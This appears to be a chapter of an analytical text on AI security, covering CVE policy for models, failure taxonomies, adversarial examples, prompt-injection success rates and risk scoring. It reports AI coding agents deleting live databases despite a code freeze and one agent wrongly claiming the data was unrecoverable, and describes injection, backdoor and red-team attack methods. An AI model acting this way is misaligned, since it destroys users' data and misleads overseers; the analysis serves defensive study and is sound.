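The CVE records for GitLab and REMS concern products that use a model. If the weakness lies at least partly in the model itself, it might seem that the model should have a record of its own. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sets out the case against this. (A framework is the software that loads a model's weights and runs them.) The argument goes roughly as follows:

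1. CVE records exist to track discrete flaws that somebody can fix, in products whose confidentiality, integrity or availability they violate.
2. A model is a file of numbers. When an attacker gets a bad output from it, the model has still performed its calculation as designed.
3. The real fault is in the surrounding software, which gave the attacker too much access or failed to check the queries and outputs.
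4. Where a susceptibility does belong to the model, all models share it, so a record for one model would only repeat that a known type of attack exists.
5. Developers can patch frameworks and applications, so records about those lead to repairs.

NVIDIA compares models with databases. In one form of SQL injection, an attacker extracts secrets from a database one bit at a time through carefully chosen queries. The database answers each query correctly, and the flaw is in the application that passed them on. NVIDIA applies this reasoning to five types of attack.

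| Attack | Where NVIDIA locates the fault |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | The application's access control and handling of outputs |
| Extracting training data | Missing protections in the system, such as monitoring of queries |
| Inputs that cause wrong or forbidden outputs | The application, which does not detect or limit them |
| Malicious code that runs when a model loads | The file format or the framework |
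| Poisoned training data that plants a hidden behaviour | Possibly the weights themselves |

The last row is NVIDIA's one exception. If somebody has deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model, users can identify and remove the specific poisoned file, so a CVE record might help. NVIDIA still thinks that checking where models and data come from would often work better.

The argument is strongest for malicious code in model files, where converting the file to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model's behaviour. It is weaker elsewhere, because its first premise is narrower than the CVE definition, which also covers violations of an implicit security policy. The second premise would rule out vulnerabilities in ordinary software too, since every faulty program carries out its instructions exactly as written. Users care whether the result is what the maker intended,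 and makers work hard to train models to refuse dangerous requests and resist injected ones. A model that fails to do so has not behaved as intended, even if its arithmetic was correct. MITRE's view that insecure behaviour counts whatever its origin supports this conclusion.

There is some evidence against the fourth premise too. In November 2026 Amazon published a CVE record, which CIRCL reproduces, for Kiro Web, a service for programmers. A remote attacker could run commands in a customer's development environment by getting the agent to repeat crafted content. The flaw arose when the service was used with "specific models such as" DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, two versions of MiniMax and Qwen3-coder-next, so models evidently differ in ways that matter to security. But Amazon filed the record against Kiro Web, fixed the flaw itself and told customers they didn't need to do anything, which is how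 NVIDIA thinks the system should work.

CVE's own working group on AI leans towards NVIDIA's position but doesn't go as far. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that in October the group presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE numbers, including prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The board also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

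The operational rules don't exclude models. Numbering authorities must not decide whether to issue a number based solely on the type of technology, and the rules give artificial intelligence as an example. The authorities may also treat a product that somebody has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, which is consistent with NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights.

The case for model-level records begins with the purpose of CVE. Jerry Gamblin of the company Empirical Security argues that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, according to notes on a July 2026 forum (CVE Program, 2026). Without a shared name, people who find the same flaw may not realise they are discussing the same thing. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, a security vendor's blog post, applies this point to AI. If every researcher describes a data-poisoning method differently, it becomes harder to write detection rules,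 design countermeasures and set repair deadlines. This supports giving AI-specific problems some identifier, though it need not be a CVE number.

Another premise is the CVE rule that products made vulnerable by the same faulty code must share a single CVE number. A popular model may be inside hundreds of products. If a flaw is in the model's weights, giving each product its own record would spread one problem across hundreds of entries, and a developer about to adopt the model might not find any of them. This argument assumes that weights count as code, which is debatable because developers don't write them line by line.

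Repair is a more serious problem. A CVE record normally lists which versions have the flaw, and users update to one that doesn't. But retraining a model may only make a bad output less likely. MITRE advises testers to run each test several times because a model's responses vary, and to test again whenever the weights change. If an attack that used to work half the time now works once in a thousand attempts, it is unclear whether the supplier can honestly mark that version as repaired.

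Records for applications and frameworks look like the right default, because most reported flaws occur there and developers can repair them most reliably there. A record for a model seems justified when a particular release has a flaw that comparable models lack and users can switch to something better. That standard easily covers deliberately poisoned weights, but not general susceptibility to prompt injection.

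#### What the CVE list contains so far

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of several AI agents to sort them, using an "actor-critic" arrangement where one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system put each record into one of three classes: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain (the software that AI products depend on), and adversarial AI (attacks aimed at the AI itself). It then matched the adversarial records to the attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

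About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Traditional supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial AI made up 0.52%, or fewer than 700. This two-to-one ratio is consistent with the working group's impression that most problems arise in the software around models. Adversarial AI records have become more common since 2024, although some attack types in NIST's taxonomy still have very few.

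The smaller figures are sensitive to sorting mistakes. If the system had wrongly labelled one ordinary record in 200 as adversarial, it would have produced about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the class contains. Errors in the records can also distort counts by CWE number. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. One was a flaw in the IBM i operating system that lets a logged-in user run code with an administrator's authority. Its description doesn't mention a language model or a prompt, so somebody probably chose the wrong number.

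The counts also can't settle the argument about models. If numbering authorities follow NVIDIA's advice and don't issue records for models, few model flaws will appear on the list, however common they are in practice.

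## Failures with no attacker

Security catalogues such as CVE record flaws mainly because an attacker might use them. Dependability engineering, which studies how far people can justifiably rely on a computer system, began with unintended failures and added attacks later. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) traces its vocabulary back to a committee formed in 1980. A 1992 book was the first to add malicious faults to that vocabulary.

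### Fault, error and failure

A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, not a mistake made by a person. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years until some input activates them. Many errors never become failures, because the system overwrites the bad data or never uses it.

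When one component fails, its failure is a fault for the next component. In the example of the mail assistant's ambiguous order, the user wanted the mail archived, so the model fails when it produces a deletion request. For the delete tool, that request is an external fault, meaning one from outside the tool. The assistant as a whole now contains an error but hasn't failed, and a confirmation screen could still catch the request. Without one, the tool runs the request and the user loses the mail.

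Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as "an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system". The definition doesn't mention an attacker. They compare an intruder to a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding in the hardware.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults partly by intent. A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to cause harm, and an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside. Faults that people cause without malice are either mistakes, which are unintended actions, or bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues also separate accidents from incompetence, since some harmful decisions come from people who lack the skill for the job. They acknowledge that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to tell the two apart.

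The user's vague order was a mistake, but the missing confirmation step was more likely a bad decision by a designer who wanted to save the user some clicks. Avižienis and colleagues say that such deliberate faults usually come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost, and that people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. If a stranger's hidden instruction causes the deletion instead, that instruction is a malicious fault, but the missing confirmation is still a bad decision. Malice is therefore a property of individual faults, and an attack will usually include some faults introduced without intent to harm.

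### Eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), published by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorts machine learning failures by intent, to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary for them. It classes a failure as intentional if an active adversary causes it while trying to subvert the system. It lists eleven intentional failures and notes whether each breaks the usual rules about access.

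| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No |
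| Reprogramming | Gets the model to do a task its maker never intended | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Makes an object that the model misidentifies | No |
| Malicious provider | Supplies a model, then recovers the customer's training data | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model that other people download | Yes |
| Backdoor | Trains in a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Yes |
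| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary flaw in the software around the model | Yes |

In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker sends the system the kind of input any user may send. These attacks can't be identified by the attacker's access, which may be why the taxonomy relies so heavily on intent.

An unintentional failure, by contrast, is one in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". There are six:

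- *Reward hacking*: a system that learns from rewards finds a way to collect them without doing what its designer wanted.
- *Side effects*: a robot that earns a reward for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way.
- *Distributional shift*: conditions change after training. In one experiment, a program that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation no longer avoided it once researchers had moved the lava slightly.
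- *Natural adversarial examples*: the system gets an unaltered input wrong, and somebody finds that input by searching for hard cases.
- *Common corruption*: the system can't cope with noise, fog, tilting, zooming or changes in contrast.
- *Incomplete testing*: the developers didn't test the system in realistic conditions, such as a street where the wind has knocked down a stop sign.

The two definitions don't match, because one describes a cause and the other describes an outcome. "Formally correct but completely unsafe" fits reward hacking, since the system did maximise its reward. It doesn't fit common corruption, because labelling a grainy photograph of a cat as a dog isn't even formally correct.

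A more serious problem is that the taxonomy can classify the same wrong diagnosis as either a perturbation attack or common corruption, depending on whether someone caused it deliberately. Its example of a perturbation attack is an X-ray to which someone has added noise, changing a model's output from normal to abnormal. Its examples of common corruption also include noise in images, so the same error caused by a grainy X-ray from a hospital's ageing scanner would count as an unintentional failure. The harm would also be classified differently, because Siva Kumar and colleagues put perturbation attacks under integrity and every unintentional failure under "safety of the system".

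The division has practical consequences because Microsoft built the taxonomy into its process for developing secure software. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the company's incident responders also received a "bug bar", a scale for rating how serious a flaw is. Lawyers need to know whether anybody meant to cause a failure, but an engineer repairing the X-ray model needs to know whether the two failures have the same source.

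### Noise, attacks and the decision boundary

They can have the same source, which can be explained geometrically. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is called a decision boundary. If an ordinary image lies very close to a boundary, a small change to its pixel values in the right direction changes its label.

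Many researchers were surprised by the first attacks that used such small pushes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the attacks should not have been surprising, given how often the same classifiers fail on random noise. Their calculation starts from an image the classifier labels correctly and assumes that the nearby decision boundary is flat.

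1. Let d be the shortest distance from the image to the boundary. Because the boundary is flat, only movement straight towards it matters, and movement in any other direction runs parallel to it.
2. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each of the image's n numbers, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary then also follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however large n is.
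3. The classifier gets the noisy image wrong when that part is greater than d. The probability of this is p = 1 − Φ(d/s), where Φ(t) is the chance that a value from the standard bell curve falls below t.
4. Solving for the distance gives d = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the boundary is about 2.33s away, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squared amounts that average s² each, so its typical length is s√n, or about 388s for this image. A change about 167 times shorter than the noise is therefore enough to cause an error if it points in the right direction. Reducing the error rate to one in a million moves the boundary only to 4.75s.

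The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Ford and colleagues give an example with s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, too short to reach the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a 32 by 32 colour image, its length is 5.54.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used a standard attack algorithm to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The algorithm can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

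They also found that a remedy for either attacks or random noise often helped with the other. Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, made the network more tolerant of random noise. Training on noisy images gave moderate protection against attacks. Several published defences that other researchers had already shown not to work against attacks didn't help with noise either.

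#### What the flat boundary leaves out

A real boundary can curve. If a thin spike of the wrong region extends towards an image, random noise will almost never land in it, and the formula will overestimate the distance to the nearest error. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an account in which strong curvature or sharp corners are essential to why attacks can succeed so close to natural images.

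A picture also has more than one boundary around it. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack algorithm found one at 0.189, which is reasonably close. But when the search allowed any wrong label, the algorithm found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

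*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (November 2026) measured the distance to the boundary and found that it grows smoothly from one axis to the next, mostly over the first few dimensions. A single flat boundary wouldn't produce this pattern, because a step at right angles to the shortest route never gets closer to the boundary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on the region of the space that a network assigns to a class. The more dimensions that region has, the closer it is to a random starting image.

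One result in Ford and colleagues' paper holds for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate is 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33s of an error. This result applies only to the noisy copies, not to the clean image that people usually worry about.

A classifier that performs well in random noise may still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose the boundary is flat and 10s away, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. A tester who adds random noise will never see an error, but an attacker can reach the boundary with a change about a fortieth of the length of the noise. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) attributes this combination of robustness to noise and vulnerability to attack to a moderate gap between typical images and the boundary.

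A defence against attacks can also make accidental failures worse. Ford and colleagues examined a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training had made resistant to small changes. It classified 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. For small colour images, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. So a nearby decision boundary can explain both an attack with a slightly altered image and an accidental error on a grainy one, but some corruptions may not share a weakness with any attack.

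### An ontology with room for ordinary users

Microsoft's later framework has headings for system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. It treats intent only as a fact about the actor and doesn't divide failures by it. Siva Kumar also worked on this framework, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as an ontology, meaning a set of categories and the relations between them. Their team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and five case studies illustrate the framework.

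| System | Actor | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Adversarial user | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | Victim may lose money or have their identity stolen |
| Chatbot | Distressed user | Improper safety training | Possible harm to the user's mental health |
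| Image generator | Average user | Model bias | Images that may reinforce gender stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | Adversarial user | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | Unauthorised privileges |

In the first case, the model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when they were part of an image. In the second, the team built a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam to test how well a leading model could persuade people to do risky things.

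In the chatbot study, team members held long conversations with the chatbot in which they played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. They were working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. For the image generator, the team wrote requests that mentioned a secretary and a boss without specifying either person's gender, sent each request 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand.

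The fifth case is an ordinary software security problem. The application used an outdated component for handling video, and a malicious file could make the server send requests to internal systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The product's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

The table lists almost the same weakness for the scammer and the distressed user. The 2019 taxonomy would have put them in different halves, if it covered the distressed user at all. But the match may not mean much, because "insufficient safety training" is so broad. A model might need different training to recognise a scam than to respond well to grief. Only the entry for the video case describes a weakness precisely enough for a developer to know what to repair.

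The framework also fits benign actors less neatly than its description suggests. It defines a weakness as whatever makes "the attack possible", so the case of the distressed user has no weakness unless asking for help counts as an attack. In both benign cases, some or all of the tactics listed come from a vocabulary for attackers. The chatbot study lists "defense evasion", with role-playing as the technique, but the person in distress isn't evading anything, and the tester is the one role-playing. An incident report that copied this format would attribute to an ordinary user a technique they never used.

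Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless think that failures with ordinary users deserve more attention. If a model produces the same harmful content for someone who tricked it and for someone who didn't, they think the second case is probably worse. They add that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent and so overlooks how systems can fail by accident.

Such failures are also harder to assess than traditional vulnerabilities, which are usually reproducible and whose severity is easier to judge. A tester who finds one harmful reply may not know how often it would recur, why the model produced it, or whether other people would agree that it was harmful.

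### Two deleted databases

Accidents with agents are often easier to analyse than harmful replies, because nobody disputes that deleting a company's data is bad. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked when queries returned no results.

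That explanation deserves little weight. A language model's account of its own behaviour is more generated text, and the same agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. SaaStr's account of the incident describes a weakness that is easier to check. The application used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it. Lemkin hadn't realised this. The freeze existed only as instructions to the model, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and nothing in Replit's platform could enforce it.

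The agent could change live data while doing development work, and no technical control enforced the rule against changes. Both weaknesses existed regardless of what happened inside the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". The company then separated the development and live databases.

Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database. However, when a user publishes an application, changes to the structure of the development database, which can include deleted tables, carry over to the live one. An unnoticed mistake in development could therefore still affect the live data.

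A similar accident in April 2026 began with a key that works like a password. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours and attributes the incident to the agent misinterpreting a routine task.

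The misinterpretation explains why the agent tried to delete something, but an access token made the deletion possible. PocketOS's founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, wrote that the agent had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also carried authority over everything else in its account with Railway, the cloud provider, including permission to delete stored data. Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system carried out the deletion because the request was properly authenticated with a valid token.

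The main weakness was a token with far more authority than its purpose required. PocketOS had stored it where an agent could read it. The deletion also erased the backups. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, and had extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Such a delay would protect against both an agent's mistake and a thief with the same token.

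Nothing in either record suggests that the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. If it had been, it would resemble an attacker more than a faulty tool. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, so these were not isolated events. Cyera sells AI security products, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject. A collection of known cases also can't show how often agents work without incident.

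### Whether accidents belong to security

Some specialists would object to treating these deletions as security matters, because every program has bugs and most bugs harm somebody a little. If a security weakness needs no attacker, a slow reply or a clumsy summary might seem to count as one, and "security" would come to mean "quality". Security teams would then spend their time on complaints that other engineers could handle better, and their skill at anticipating a determined opponent would go to waste. NIST's taxonomy of attacks keeps its scope manageable by leaving out failures that have no adversary.

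This objection is partly right. The study of the image generator found a real problem, but calling it a security problem adds nothing. Drawing the boss as a man broke no rule about who may see, change or use something. Microsoft's team classifies such results under safety and keeps security as a separate category of impact.

Security can also be defined by authorisation rather than malice. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of "unauthorized access to, or handling of, system state". By this definition, a slow reply is not a security failure, but the PocketOS deletion is, because nobody had authorised the agent to use the token, let alone to delete the database. The Replit case depends on what "authorised" means. The platform allowed the agent to write to the live database, but the owner had forbidden it to change anything. If the owner's instructions count, the deletion was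 a security breach even though there was no attacker.

By this test, the loss that the mail assistant's own user caused may be a quality problem, but the delete tool is still a security concern. A weakness is a security concern if someone without authority could use it to violate the security policy, and an accident can reveal it to the system's owner. If PocketOS had blamed its deletion on a badly behaved agent and left the token in the file, the next person to find the token could have deleted the database on purpose.

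## How an attacker changes the odds

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the access token by chance. An attacker would have searched for such a token and been much more likely to find it.

An accident happens only if ordinary use produces an input that the model mishandles. The mail assistant's user might type "Clear out last year's mail" once a year, and the model might usually understand it. A stranger attacking the assistant can write whatever message seems most likely to work, then reword and resend it each time it fails. If guessing the user's password is easier, the stranger can do that instead.

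### Repeated tries and coincidences

Suppose an injected instruction works 1% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that n tries all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 tries and 99% for 459. The same arithmetic applies to accidents, but a user who gives one risky instruction a year would take 100 years to reach 63%.

Adding checks protects less against an attacker who knows their weaknesses than against accidents. Suppose the assistant's maker puts three checks between the model and the delete tool, and each wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, a harmful request made by accident gets past all three once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But an attacker who knows how to get past each check can combine the three tricks in one message.

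Detailed refusal messages help attackers as well as confused users. Even an attacker who starts with no tricks may not need a million tries if the assistant reveals which check refused a request, because the attacker can then work on one check at a time. That takes about 100 tries per check, or 300 in all, provided that a trick that beats one check still works when combined with tricks for the others. If the assistant reveals nothing, the attacker has to keep trying until a single request happens to beat all three checks at once.

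The one-in-a-million figure can also be wrong for accidents. Suppose the maker uses one language model for all three checks, with a different prompt for each. A request that the model misreads may then get past all of them. If a tenth of each check's mistakes come from such requests, all three fail together at least 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 1%), a thousand times more often than one in a million. If all their mistakes have this shared cause, three checks are no better than one.

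Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports tests of the model, describes two layers of defence in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Probes inspect what tools return to the model, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat both "independently". An attack does have to defeat both, and because the layers examine different material, their mistakes should overlap less. But finding out whether their failures are statistically independent would require measuring how often both miss the same attack.

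### Success rates by number of attempts

The Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, reports how the success of prompt injection grows with the number of attempts. The test comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. For the test, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The attacks try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

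The last column below is a calculation from the one-attempt rate, for comparison.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The comparison is rough for Fable 5.1 because the 0.1% figure is rounded. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

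These attacks were fixed in advance, so they test a model only against known attacks. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves through practice. In the coding test, Gray Swan optimised a stronger version of Shade on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those same scenarios. The results below are for models that reason before answering, with and without Anthropic's probes.

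| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

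When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test without probes, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. The safeguard against helping hackers had given attackers who use injection an easier target.

Anthropic calls the Shade test "highly permissive" because real attackers can seldom practise on the exact system they mean to attack, and repeated attempts may get them detected. That is a fair reason not to read 56.87% as a forecast, but a low score on a fixed test is not a forecast either. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code with its automatic safety checks on. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack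 succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that specific target, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. He set up a website so that the agent's own reasonable steps in handling a download led it to run the attacker's file, without any harmful instruction to detect.

The OpenAI figures reported in the press are averages over attempts, so they don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports a score for its successor that implies a rate of about 2.9%.

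### Why real tries are not independent

Putting an average like 2.9% into the formula for repeated tries would usually give a wrong result, which could be too high or too low.

The formula overestimates the attacker's success when some targets are harder than others and the attacker repeats the same kind of attempt. Suppose one assistant in ten has settings that let each try succeed 10% of the time, while the other nine resist every try. The average success rate is 1% per try. After 100 tries at every assistant, the attacker has almost certainly broken into the weak ones and none of the rest, so the overall rate is 10%. The formula, applied to the 1% average, gives 63%.

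Results from real models also show success rates rising more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that 2025 model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 with probes on. At that rate, 200 independent attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 39 of them, but Shade broke 18.

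Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker can use each failure to improve the next try. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red by self-play, a training method in which a system improves by competing against itself or another model. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests could no longer show much difference between models.

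Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then blocks the attacker for good. On each try, the attacker wins with probability 0.01 and gets caught with probability 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495. The chance of winning before getting caught is therefore 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%, even with unlimited tries. Without detection, it would approach 100% as the number of tries grew. This protection is weaker against an attacker who can return under a new address each time, because being blocked is then only a minor setback.

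Attempts against different people are also linked. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the AI assistants reading them each had an independent 1% chance of obeying the email, about ten would obey. If they all run the same model with similar settings, the email may work on nearly all of them or almost none. The average could still be ten victims, but there might be a 1% chance that all thousand inboxes are compromised.

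### Expected loss and the worst case

An insurer would start from an average of ten victims. *Expected loss* is the frequency of each kind of event multiplied by the average damage it does, summed over all kinds. Suppose a mail assistant has 100,000 users who each ask it to clear out old mail once a year. If it wrongly deletes mail one time in a thousand, and each loss costs $500, the expected loss is 100 × $500, or $50,000 a year. On this estimate, a confirmation screen that costs $80,000 a year to run would cost more than it could save.

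The alternative is to estimate the *worst case within a budget*, which is the largest expected loss that any attack costing a given amount could cause. Suppose an attacker with $1,000 spends $900 refining a message on a private copy of the assistant until it works half the time, then spends $100 sending it to 10,000 users. About 5,000 of them lose their mail, for a total loss of $2.5 million, and the confirmation screen looks cheap by comparison. The true worst case is at least that bad and may be worse, because someone may find a better way to spend the $1,000.

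Past frequencies can mislead a defender, because an attacker may do something new or change methods once the most common problem has been fixed. Worst-case analysis doesn't account for how likely an attack is, so a defender who relied on it alone could spend without limit on protecting things no attacker wants. Its results also depend heavily on the attacker's assumed budget, because almost any system fails against somebody with enough money.

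The Shade results show that the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same safeguard. Anthropic's probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, which would be a very large gain if each attacker had only one try. But with 200 tries per scenario, Shade broke all 40 scenarios with or without the probes. How much the probes help therefore depends on how many tries an attacker can make before somebody notices.

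Past frequencies are the better guide to accidents when there are enough records, but for attacks it makes more sense to estimate what each plausible attacker has the resources to do, then weight the result by how likely that attacker is to want the asset. The weighting will often be a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that everyone is equally likely to be a target.

### What severity scores include

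Many organisations decide which vulnerabilities to repair first by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 4.0, released in 2023, takes account of the attacker in its basic score by asking:

- whether the attacker can work over a network or needs to be nearby, logged in to the machine or physically present
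- whether the attacker has to get round built-in protections
- whether the attack depends on conditions in the target that the attacker doesn't control
- what level of access the attacker needs beforehand
- whether another person has to do something, such as open a message

The rest of the basic score measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The stranger's attack on the mail assistant would look serious because it works over the internet, needs no account, and the user only has to ask for a summary.

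People who assign the scores should assume that the attacker already knows the target well, which makes the basic score closer to a worst case than to a frequency. But the score sets no limit on the attacker's effort, and it treats a trick that works on the first try much like one that needs 200. The question about conditions in the target does allow for attacks that may need repeating, but it has only two possible answers, so it can't distinguish ten tries from ten thousand. The score also leaves out what the attacker wants, how much the attacker would gain, and how often an ordinary user might trigger the same weakness by mistake.

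CVSS has an optional adjustment for whether attacks are already happening or a working demonstration exists. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. This estimate is closer to a frequency, but it covers only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, so a flaw in a company's private assistant doesn't get one. Teams that repair flaws strictly in order of score ignore FIRST's warning that the basic CVSS score measures severity rather than risk.

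### Whether scale makes accidents behave like attacks

At a large enough scale, the difference between accidents and attacks may seem to disappear. In a service that handles a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million coincidence happens about a thousand times daily. Users try so many phrasings, file formats and odd combinations of requests that they may find every weakness without intending to.

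Ordinary use will reveal many weaknesses, but it explores some inputs heavily and others hardly at all. Suppose someone trained a model to misbehave when it reads a particular string of 12 random letters and digits. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ such strings. If the model received a billion requests a day, each containing one of these strings at random, the right one would turn up about once in 13 million years, but the person who planted it can trigger the misbehavior with one request. For the same reason, adding random noise to an image can fail to reveal errors that a classifier makes on very similar images.

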